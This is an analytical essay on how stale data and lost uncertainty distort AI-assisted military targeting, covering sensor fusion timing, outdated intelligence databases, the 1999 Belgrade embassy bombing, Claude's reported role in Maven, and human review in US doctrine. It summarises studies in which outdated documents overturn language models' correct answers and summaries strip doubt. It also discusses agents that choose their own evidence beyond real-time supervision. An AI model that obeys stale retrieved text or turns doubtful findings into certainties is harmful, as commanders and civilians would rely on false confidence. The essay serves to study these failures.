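Suppose that n sensors have the same period P and delay d but report at unrelated moments, and that the rule needs reports from any k of them. On average,

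decision age = d + Pk / (n + 1)

The formula holds because, at a random moment, each sensor's age is equally likely to lie anywhere between d and d + P. The n ages cut this interval into n + 1 pieces of the same average length, and the kth-lowest age lies k pieces above d. With three sensors, a period of 10 s and a delay of 1 s, the decision age averages 3.5 s if the rule requires one sensor, 6 s if it requires two and 8.5 s if it requires all three. A truck travelling at 15 m per second covers about 53 m in 3.5 s and 128 m in 8.5 s. With nine sensors, the average ranges from 2 s if any one is enough to 10 s if all nine are required.

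Irregular sources make the wait longer. A listening post, for example, reports only when somebody transmits. If three such posts each deliver a report every 10 s on average, at random moments, the decision age for all three averages 1 + 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 19.3 s. The decision age also has no upper limit, because a radio operator can stay silent for an hour.

Monzon Baeza simulated the surveillance of a port approach with six sources: a radar, ship transponders, a daylight camera, an infrared camera, a drone and underwater microphones. The sources updated every 1.5 to 10 s. He kept the sensors and the network the same but varied how many sources a decision required. The mean decision age was 0.75 s when any one source sufficed and 7.10 s when all six were required. He set the acceptable limit at 6.49 s, the time a patrol boat takes to cover 100 m at about 30 knots. The decision age never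 exceeded this limit when up to four sources were required, but exceeded it 14% of the time with five and 62% of the time with all six.

When the rule required five sources, the drone alone determined the decision age in 42% of cases and the two cameras together in 2.1%, so faster cameras would have made almost no difference. But losing the daylight camera increased how often the decision age exceeded the limit from 14% to 62%, because the rule then required all five remaining sources, including the slowest.

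These figures come from a single author's simulation, not an operational system, and he chose the periods of four of the six sources himself. His formulas match his simulation closely, which shows that the mathematics is right but not that military systems behave this way. By definition, requiring more of the same sources never makes the evidence fresher. How much older it gets depends on the sensors, and the rule had less effect when he gave them all similar periods. A strict rule may also be worth the wait. In the region with 50 launchers, requiring alarms from two independent sensors cut false alarms from 199 to about 4.

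### How fast records go out of date

A few seconds make no difference to a building. What matters is whether its use has changed since anyone last checked. In the simplest model, sites change at a constant rate h per year, and the probability that a site has changed after T years is

P(changed) = 1 − exp(−hT)

T is the age of the record. For illustration, if h is 1% a year, a site with seven-year-old evidence has a 6.8% chance of having changed, or about 68 in a list of 1,000 such sites. The table gives the expected number for other rates and ages.

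| Record age | h = 0.5% a year | h = 1% a year | h = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 10 | 49 |
| 7 years | 34 | 68 | 295 |
| 20 years | 95 | 181 | 632 |

Not every change puts civilians at risk, since a warehouse may have become a barracks. The constant rate is also a simplifying assumption. Armed forces that expect an attack often leave their known bases, so records may go out of date fastest just before a war, when planners need them most.

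Software that measures T from the date of the last edit will underestimate the risk. If an analyst established a depot's function in 2013 and a colleague converted its coordinates to a new format in 2025, then in 2026 the software would put the chance of a change at 1%, while the model gives 12% for the record's true age of 13 years.

A single date for a whole record can mislead even when it reflects a real check. A new satellite image may confirm a building's position and outline without showing who uses it. If the analyst then marks the entire record as checked, the building's old function appears as current as its location. Each fact therefore needs its own date. A strike recommendation may combine last night's image, last week's intercept and a function established in 2013. If the case for the strike depends on that function, the decision rests on 13-year-old evidence.

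### MIDB and MARS

US forces keep many of these records in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report that relies largely on unnamed sources, dates MIDB to the 1980s. OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency’s Data Base* dates it to the 1990s. Bloomberg also reviewed the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, which describes MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. If nobody records that a military building has become a school, the building can therefore stay on a target list and never reach the no-strike list.

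*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains why updating MIDB is slow. People have to update its records largely by hand, and it can't use machine learning or automation to help. It can't store everything its military users need. Only certain defence organisations may change records on a given subject. According to FedTech (2019), multiple partners also can't work on the same problem in it at once. Hundreds of other tools draw on MIDB, so an old entry can spread far beyond the database.

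The GAO report examined MIDB's replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), and its one recommendation was a better plan for consulting future users. The report is good evidence of a bottleneck, but GAO did not measure how many of MIDB's entries were wrong.

DIA began developing MARS in 2018. Its then-director, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, wanted a first working version within three years and preferably two, Inside Defense reported. In late 2020 GAO still classed the system as an experimental demonstration. The head of the program later expected full capability in early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. But the April 2026 doctrine still relies on MIDB for authoritative targeting data, and Bloomberg says the full changeover is years behind schedule.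 DIA had told GAO that it planned no significant upgrade to MIDB in the meantime, so each delay has kept users on the older system longer.

MARS may speed up the work, but moving a record into a new database doesn't verify it. An import could make old entries look current by giving them a new date. GAO also reported that the technology for automating MARS was immature. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or change records, but it was unclear how the agency would check them all in time. More contributors would probably keep more entries up to date but also leave more of them unverified.

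Some new observations never reach the authoritative targeting database. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to it, and that the problem continues. A 2019 remark about the site in Minab reportedly went into such a tool. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* (2026) reports that Greg Ryckman, a deputy director of DIA, also described valuable intelligence as stuck in disconnected systems.

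Outdated targeting records can take a long time to update. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand targets there. They redirected satellites to take new pictures, but the critical updates still took more than a year.

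### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Outdated records can also stop a check from catching someone else's mistake. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. Machine learning played no part. The fullest official accounts are the State Department's presentation to the Chinese government, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), and the CIA director's testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

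The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that procured military supplies. The CIA had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps that staff consulted marked the building. An intelligence officer tried to work out its position from street numbers. The officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from two hotels and a party headquarters with known addresses about a mile to the east, and assumed that parallel streets used the same numbering. Some of the assumptions behind this method were wrong, and the officer located the target at the embassy, about 300 m from the real headquarters. Soldiers use such techniques to find an approximate location on the ground, but Tenet testified that nobody should use them to aim bombs.

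Staff then checked the coordinates against several databases to see whether an embassy, hospital or school stood nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy placed it at the site it had left in 1996, some four miles away, so the check found no embassy near the target. The correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite images showed what looked like an office building, without flags or seals.

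Several databases gave little more protection than one. Pickering acknowledged that the agencies had not built the target and "no-hit" databases independently, so the old address appeared in both. In a further check by the US European Command, reviewers compared the coordinates in the target file with those that an imagery analyst had entered in the database for the same target. Because this check was circular, a match could rule out a typing error but could not confirm that the analyst had identified the right building.

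The CIA held three meetings to review the proposed target, but nobody presented or questioned the method used to determine the coordinates. The target file went forward without any warning that the evidence for the location was weak, and reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon assumed that the coordinates were accurate.

One intelligence officer had doubts. He had learned of the target by chance and remembered that the headquarters stood a block away. On May 4 he phoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. He then left for training and returned on May 7 to find the building on that night's target list. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency. In the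 official accounts, Pickering says the officer's doubts arose early in the process and Tenet says they arose very late, but both say that nobody suspected the building was an embassy.

Defense Secretary William Cohen gave the first public explanation, which was wrong. According to the *Transcript* of a Pentagon briefing on May 10, he said that the bombing instructions had relied on an outdated map. Tenet later objected that critics made too much of the map and too little of the databases. He told Congress that the misidentification would not have occurred if the databases had contained the embassy's correct location. That is doubtful for the original choice of building, since the officer was looking for a different address. It is much more plausible for the review, where a correct entry would have shown an embassy at the aim point.

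CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported that China rejected the American explanation as "unconvincing" and said the United States must have known where the embassy was. The explanation comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and Pickering gave it before investigators had questioned everyone involved, but in it the government also admitted many embarrassing failures. Outsiders can't verify most of the details, but the circular check and the copied databases are dangerous whatever the motive for the bombing.

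*Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that two months before the bombing, Tenet urged the agencies in a secret document to keep their databases fit for the military's daily use instead of updating them in a crisis. After the bombing, he testified that managers often cut database upkeep first when resources were tight, and that staff saw the work as unrewarding. Analysts gave priority to military targets, which could endanger US forces, and paid little attention to places that nobody intended to strike.

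After the bombing, the government ordered its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and promised to ask other governments for the locations of their buildings. This is sensible for embassies, because their governments want people to know where they are, but nobody has the same duty to tell the Pentagon about a new school in Iran.

### What the checks would cost

The easiest check on a live feed is to display the age of its data. Monzon Baeza points out that a track symbol two seconds old looks the same as one four minutes old. He proposes dividing the decision age by the acceptable limit and warning the operator when the result exceeds 1. A stricter system could withhold permission to fire above that value. In his port simulation, this would have held up 14% of decisions under the five-source rule and 62% under the six-source rule, including some that involved real threats.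 He treats the idea as a direction for later work and leaves the choice of limit to policymakers.

Records could have expiry dates, after which the software would no longer propose a strike until somebody had checked the site again. In the record-change model, the maximum age for an acceptable probability p is

T = −ln(1 − p) / h

If p is 2%, this limit is about two years when h is 1% a year, but under five months when h is 5%. Suppose that h is 1% and that 1,000 records have ages spread evenly between 0 and 10 years. A two-year limit would block 800 of them, but only about 46 of the blocked sites would have changed. For each outdated target blocked, the military would also lose the use of about 16 valid ones until analysts rechecked them. About 2 of the 200 records still in use would be outdated.

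Keeping these records from expiring would take 500 checks a year for 1,000 sites. At four hours each, that is about one full-time analyst's work, so 50,000 sites would need about 50 analysts. Analysts may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said he was already struggling to fill its posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

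Analysts could save time by rechecking the riskiest records first. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sites change at 5.5% a year and the other 900 at 0.5%, which again averages 1%. After seven years, about 32 of the volatile sites and 31 of the others will have changed. Checking the 100 volatile sites would therefore find about 32 outdated records, while checking 100 sites at random would find about 6. However, the 31 outdated records among the stable sites would remain undetected, and analysts would have to know which sites are volatile. If they rank sites only by military importance, they will repeat the priorities that Tenet described. A building beside a housing estate should be checked before a remote radar station, even if both are equally likely to have changed, because a mistake there would kill more people.

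Automated change detection can help analysts choose which sites to recheck. The software compares a new image with an older one and flags differences such as a new wall or a painted playground. Suppose it flags 80% of the sites whose use has changed and 10% of the rest. If 68 of 1,000 sites had changed, it would flag 54 of them and miss 14. It would also flag 93 sites whose use hadn't changed, because of shadows, parked vehicles or new roofs. Analysts would have 147 sites to examine instead of 1,000, but they would still need recent images of all 1,000.

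The 14 missed sites would tend to be those where the images don't show the change. A building can change tenants without looking any different from above, and the Belgrade embassy looked like an office block from that angle. The software also misses changes made before the older image was taken. If a barracks became a school in 2016 and the older image dates from 2018, both images will show a school and the software will find no change. Newer tools that re-read written intelligence could catch some of these cases, if someone recorded the change.

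The strictest check is to bar the software from recommending a strike unless the target file gives an observation date for every fact the case depends on, including the site's function. This would prevent a recent edit to the file from being mistaken for a recent observation of the site. However, old databases may not contain these dates. If 300 of 1,000 records lacked them, the software would withhold those 300 sites, most of them probably valid targets, until analysts had traced the original observations or repeated them.

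Under pressure, staff might type in today's date. Designers could make this harder by having the software copy the date from the original image or report and require a link to it. They could also soften the rule by showing undated facts to analysts, marked "date unknown", while keeping them out of strike recommendations. An analyst could then see that the depot once housed a missile battalion and order a new look, but the software could not use that entry to raise its estimate of the odds that a truck from the depot is a launcher.

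## Ranking targets and summarising evidence

Suppose these steps end with the truck labelled "launcher, 94%". The software still has to compare it with hundreds of other candidates, match it with a weapon and draft the text a reviewer will read. Each task condenses earlier results, often omitting doubts that the earlier steps recorded.

### One label, one point, one rank

A simple way to rank targets is to rate each one on several scales and add up the ratings with fixed weights. Staff might rate importance, urgency and ease of attack from 0 to 10 and weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If every launcher gets 9 for importance, a launcher that gets 8 for urgency and 5 for ease of attack scores 7.9. The software scores every candidate this way and sorts them by score.

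Maven's own scoring formula is not public. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an algorithm in Maven also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. Users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the truck example, a nearby aircraft would raise the rating for ease of attack and move the truck up the list, even though nobody had learned anything new about the truck.

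The importance score of 9 depends only on the label. If the software keeps only the most probable label, a truck with a 51% probability of being a launcher gets the same 9 as one with 94%. Even if every entry on a list of 1,000 has an accurate probability of 94%, about 60 will be misidentified, and the sorted list won't show which. If a commander picks ten entries, the chance that all ten are correctly identified is only 54%, assuming independent errors.

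The truck's position is also reduced to a single point. Its fused east–west position had a standard deviation of 8.9 m. If a second truck stands 15 m to the east, the point on the map has a 20% chance of lying closer to the wrong truck. An ellipse around the point would show the reviewer this uncertainty, which a pair of coordinates leaves out.

Ranks can make a negligible difference look decisive. Suppose the truck scores 7.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the next candidate scores 7.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the truck deserves the higher score is only about 58%, but the screen still ranks it first.

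### The selection effect

Errors in the scores also don't cancel out at the top of a sorted list. Let each candidate's score s be its true value plus a random scoring error. If true values have mean μ and variance τ², errors have mean zero and variance σ², and both follow normal distributions, then

expected true value = μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When true value and scoring error vary equally, half of a high-scoring candidate's lead over the average is error, on average. A candidate that scores 3 units above average therefore has an expected true value only 1.5 units above average, because candidates reach high scores partly by being valuable and partly by being overrated.

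The more candidates the software collects, the more error tends to inflate the top score. If the candidates' true values and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the top scorer among 10 candidates will be about 2.2 units above average, and the top scorer among 1,000 about 4.6. Half of each lead is error, so the top score is about 1.1 units too high on the short list and 2.3 on the long one.

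If all scores are equally uncertain, the formula lowers the top scores but doesn't change the order. If the quality of the evidence varies, ranking by uncorrected score becomes less reliable. Suppose that scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 500 well-documented candidates and 2 for 500 poorly documented ones. About 2 of the well-documented candidates and 45 of the poorly documented ones will score more than 3 units above average. At a score of exactly 3, the expected true value is 2.4 for a well-documented candidate and 0.6 for a poorly documented one. Sorting by uncorrected score would therefore put mostly poorly documented candidates at the top of the list.

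A target's high military value is also not evidence that it has been identified correctly. In the region with 50 launchers, the detector raised 244 alarms, of which 45 were correct. If every alarm gets a rating of 9, which is fair for a real launcher, all 244 vehicles move towards the top of the list, and 50 of them picked at random would include only about 9 launchers. Valuable targets are often rare, which makes this problem worse.

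### Claude's reported role in Maven

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, are another way to condense evidence. Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS lists a tool for analysing uploaded documents, assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a tool for building functions that call a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. An anonymous NGA official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

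The model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude. Press reports disagree about how close it came to choosing targets. In early March 2026, The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* cited two unnamed people who said that "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. About a week later, a Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* used nearly the same sentence but named only Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats the Post's first account, so it adds no independent evidence. Klare also attributes the ranking to Maven and Claude together.

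Other reports give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests targets and helps rank priorities. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that links other modules and simplifies the operator's work. It cites The Economist's Shashank Joshi, who thinks Claude doesn't directly recommend targets, and points out that Maven's fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model.

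A later BBC report falls between the two groups. The report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites people familiar with the technology who said staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A source who had watched a Palantir demonstration said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

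Some of these accounts may describe the same process in different words. If an officer asks for missile batteries near a port, the language model could turn the request into a database query, ordinary code could sort the results, and the model could then summarise them. One witness might say the model proposes targets, while another might call it an interface. Even if it is only an interface, the model influences which facts a commander reads.

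Official statements don't establish who or what drew up the ranking. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Anthropic's lawsuit against the government mentioned the use of its tools in the attack on Iran, but cited media reports as the source. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that "advanced AI tools" help staff sift data and that humans always make the final decisions. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed in March that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and said he expected them to work with other models in future.

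The Pentagon says the arrangement is now over. Anthropic had refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Manson and Eastland for Bloomberg, reported in March that Claude was still being used against Iran. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on August 27 over broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25.

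On October 5, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people had told the BBC that military operations against Iran were still using Claude the week before. The Pentagon has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it is unclear which model has replaced Claude in Maven. The weaknesses of language models matter whichever company supplies the replacement.

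### Outdated documents and lost doubts

A language model usually gets its documents through retrieval, in which software picks the texts most similar to a question and passes them to the model. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains why this can produce outdated answers. If an organisation changes a rule from 30 days to 60, both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the rule, so a retriever without information about dates has no basis for choosing the current one. The paper cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of test questions correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

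Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how outdated documents affect models' answers. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policy in which official guidance had changed, and evaluated 12 models. They counted a failure only if a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly when given the outdated one. Without any instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers by GPT-5.5, a newer model. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they used documents readily but did not reliably reject outdated ones.

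The researchers took 50 of these changes and showed four models the same old document with two different "current" dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

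These results are only partly encouraging for targeting records. To state a limit, somebody must know when a fact stopped being true, and an outdated entry survives because nobody has recorded that. The models in the main test had also learned the right answer in training, whereas a model with no other information about a foreign depot would have nothing to contradict the label "missile battalion". The main test supplied one document at a time, so it doesn't show how a model would choose between two reports that disagree.

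Language models can remove doubt when they summarise a document, even a current one. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorted 9,184 expressions from 1,200 clinical documents, such as "possible pneumonia", into five levels, from definite absence to conditions that doctors had only listed for checking. Three language models then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. Instructing them to preserve doubt didn't fully prevent this. The percentages are approximate because software marked the expressions, and human reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct.

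Repeated summaries could make the loss much worse. An analyst's note might be summarised in an intelligence report, then in a target file and finally in a one-page brief. If each of these three summaries turned two in five of the remaining doubtful statements into definite ones, and none restored the lost doubt, only 22% (0.6³) of the original doubtful statements would still look doubtful in the brief.

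Whether a summary keeps an expression of doubt may also depend on how formally it was worded. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational signs of hesitation, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. The increase in formal expressions was smaller than the loss of conversational ones. If the same happens with military text, summaries might keep "moderate confidence" from an intelligence report more often than a drone operator's "not sure, could be a water truck".

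None of these experiments tested a fielded targeting system. They show that language models can make these errors on other material, but the error rates can't be applied to Maven, because its developers may have added safeguards and its documents may be harder to interpret.

### Agents that choose the evidence

The advantages and risks are greater if a language model also decides what to look for. Davidovic (2026) examines agents, systems in which a language model plans a task, calls other software, checks the results and chooses the next step, in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* She acknowledges that it is unclear how much armed forces have used agents for data fusion.

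Davidovic argues that agents can handle material that conventional fusion software can't. An agent could read patrol reports, intercepts and operators' notes together, and a commander could change the question in plain language during an operation. In one of her examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. The agent could treat the discrepancy as important instead of averaging the counts, and direct another sensor to the area.

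Albergotti makes a similar argument about the Minab school. He writes that AI can take in far more information than current human-led systems, and that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike. AI can read more text than an analyst with an hour to read 300 reports, but this advantage only helps if the model receives the relevant documents and is asked to look for contradictions, not just to summarise the case for a strike.

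A model can also dismiss a contradiction between sensor readings by finding a plausible explanation for it. In another of Davidovic's examples, radar measures a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera measures 38 mph. The agent infers that both sensors are tracking the same vehicle and that the speeds differ because of different delays and viewing angles. That may be right, but two separate vehicles could produce the same readings. The agent's explanation has no known error rate, unlike an association gate, which has a known probability of excluding the true report.

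Davidovic opposes using AI agents for data fusion in lethal operations because they decide which evidence to collect, when they have enough and when to consult a person, and the human decision depends on those choices. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor whose police source leaves out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor makes the final decision to charge, but an innocent person ends up in court because of the omission.

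She considers the objection that people still exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan can produce results that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain. She also argues that the agent makes too many decisions for people to supervise in real time, so supervisors would need another AI system and would have to trust its interpretations too.

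The prosecutor comparison is persuasive about final approval, but it is weaker as an argument about language models in particular, because the police officer in it is human. Commanders have always depended on evidence that other people selected, and before the Belgrade bombing, human staff passed on a target without explaining how they had located it. An agent makes more selections, and they are harder to reconstruct because an investigator can question an analyst under oath but not an agent. A complete log of the documents the agent retrieved and rejected would partly address this problem, though it would not make the agent's reasons reliable.

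Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends new methods of testing, control rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Her argument applies less strongly to a tool that summarises ten documents an analyst has chosen, because the analyst can still read all ten.

### Checks on ranked lists and summaries

To show how uncertain each target's rank is, the software could draw a random score for each candidate from its uncertainty range, sort the list, and repeat this a thousand times. The screen would then show "ranks 1 to 40" for a poorly documented target and "ranks 3 to 6" for a better-known one. The software should also correct each score for the selection effect before sorting. Neither measure helps if the stated uncertainty is too small, as it will be when an outdated record looks current.

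Every claim in a summary needs a source, an observation date and a link to the original wording, so that a reader can see whether "launcher" was once "possible launcher". Dates alone had little effect in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, so software that passes records to a language model should also include each record's expiry date, for example "function last checked in 2013; treat as unknown from 2015".

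If a summary makes 12 claims and checking each against its linked source takes two minutes, 340 targets a day would require 136 hours of work, or 17 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Checking only the two claims on which a target's identity depends would take about 23 hours, or three analysts. Even correct links can't reveal a document that the summary left out, so finding one takes a separate search for facts that would disqualify the target.

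A site's priority and the probability that it has been correctly identified should remain separate numbers. Some scoring methods multiply them, which lets a high priority make up for weak evidence. A site with a priority of 10 and a 60% probability of correct identification scores 6.0, ahead of a site with a priority of 6 and a 95% probability, which scores 5.7. If staff require a probability of at least 90% before a site can be ranked, the first site is excluded whatever its priority.

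Staff would have to set that threshold before they see the values, or they might lower it for an attractive target. They would also have to check where the probability came from. The truck from the depot would pass with a probability of 94%, but that figure depends on a database entry that may be years out of date.

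## Human review before a strike

A strike recommendation still has to pass human review. Two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US military's most senior officers, set out the steps. *Target Development Standards* (2016) is a detailed instruction, and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general doctrine on targeting. Current practice may differ under the unpublished revision of April 2026.

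### The steps in US doctrine

| Step | Data error it can catch | Data error it can't catch | Can a commander skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Missing facts; coordinates that miss the building | A false function copied from the database | No |
| Vetting | A function that an agency's own reporting contradicts | A change that no agency has reported | Yes |
| Validation | A target that doesn't serve the commander's aims | A protected site recorded as a military one | No |
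| Legal review | A strike that would be unlawful on the recorded facts | False facts in the file | No, but the lawyer only advises |
| No-strike list | A target that matches a listed school, hospital or embassy | A school that nobody has listed | No |
| Collateral damage estimate | A known school near the aim point | An unrecognised school at the aim point | No, for fully developed targets |
| Positive identification | A visible mismatch between the site and the file | A change that the sensors in use can't show | No, under the usual rules of engagement |

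During target development, staff build the target file largely by copying fields from DIA's database, MIDB. If the database coordinates don't fall on the facility, staff must derive new ones from imagery. They must also check that the facility's description is current and accurate, but they won't find any errors if they can compare the description only with the old record.

During vetting, the command sends the intelligence agencies a batch of about 20 targets. The CIA, DIA, NGA and National Security Agency each vote on whether the file describes each target correctly. They can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no original reporting on a target is supposed to abstain. This sensible rule stops an agency from confirming the database merely by reading it. But DIA runs the database and also votes, so its agreement may rest on the same entry.

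The two documents differ on how much vetting matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2016 that commanders may forgo vetting but that this "is not recommended" and may significantly increase their risk. The 2018 doctrine calls it "an optional process" for targets that a commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that might have both civilian and military uses. It argues that vetting every target would overload the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. The concern about workload is fair, but under this approach a commander must already suspect a problem before asking for the check. A vote against a target also doesn't bind the commander.

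Reviewers validate a target when it enters a plan and again when it goes on the list for attack. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides, and both usually take the site's function from the file. If the file lists the site as "barracks", a lawyer can correctly conclude that barracks are a lawful target. But the law also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. A lawyer could therefore expose an old record by asking when anyone last checked the site's function, without knowing anything about the site.

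No-strike lists cover only sites that somebody has already recognised as protected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) provides for verifying these entries and changing a site's status. A site can gain or lose protection. For example, a school can lose it if soldiers use the building as a barracks.

A collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to civilians and protected buildings from a particular weapon. Suppose a building holds 150 pupils and the database lists it as barracks. Because of that listing, staff treat everyone inside as military and look for civilians only near the building. If they find none within the weapon's reach, they may record an expected civilian toll of zero.

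Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of an attack is a lawful target. A live video feed could reveal children in a yard, but if nobody looks at the site shortly before a missile launch, the identification depends on older evidence. Identification can also be wrong after long observation, as it was in the Kabul strike, where the team watched the car for eight hours.

The rules on keeping targets current have a similar gap. Staff should send a target back for vetting only if they have observed significant changes in its function, so an unnoticed change does not trigger a review. Under a second rule, each command sets a maximum age for the supporting intelligence, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. This rule offers much better protection, but it depends on the limit each command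 chooses and on whether the newer intelligence covers how the site is used.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require staff to recheck target images every five years in peacetime planning, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis. If 1% of sites change use each year, and staff spread the five-yearly checks evenly and catch every change, about 25 in every 1,000 records will be wrong at any time.

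### Why more reviewers may not help

Passing more checks can make a target look safer than it is, because the reviewers may all rely on the same information. If five reviewers each miss half of all errors, independently of one another, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if they all read the same file and nothing in it reveals the error, all five will miss it every time.

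Real errors are a mixture. Let h be the share that the file doesn't reveal, and let each of n reviewers independently miss a fraction m of the rest. The share that gets past everyone is

h + (1 − h)mⁿ

With h at 40% and m at one half, a single reviewer misses 70% of errors, five miss 42% and ten miss 40%. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce the figure below 40%. If five people read the file and a sixth exposes half of the hidden errors by checking a different source, such as a recent ground-level photograph or a public directory, the share missed drops to 22%.

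Even errors that the file reveals usually vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses half of all errors on average. Five reviewers together still miss about 30%, compared with about 3% if their misses were independent, because they mostly find the same easy errors. A military that tested its reviewers one at a time would therefore greatly overestimate how well they work as a group.

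Extra reviewers can also make each person less careful, as when staff accepted the Belgrade coordinates without verifying them. Military experts told Albergotti about a similar weakness. They said people review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for software to compare old and new images more closely. But reviewers who see only outdated information may notice nothing wrong, so they have little reason to ask for the comparison.

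A blind review, like the one suggested for drone video after the Kabul strike, could also work for fixed sites. A command could give one analyst only the coordinates and ask what is there now. The analyst would work more slowly without a file to start from, and would sometimes fail to identify a valid target.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Hehir (2026) warns in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that systems that advise on targets leave people vulnerable to this bias. Experiments support the general claim, though they vary in size and realism.

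In a classic experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

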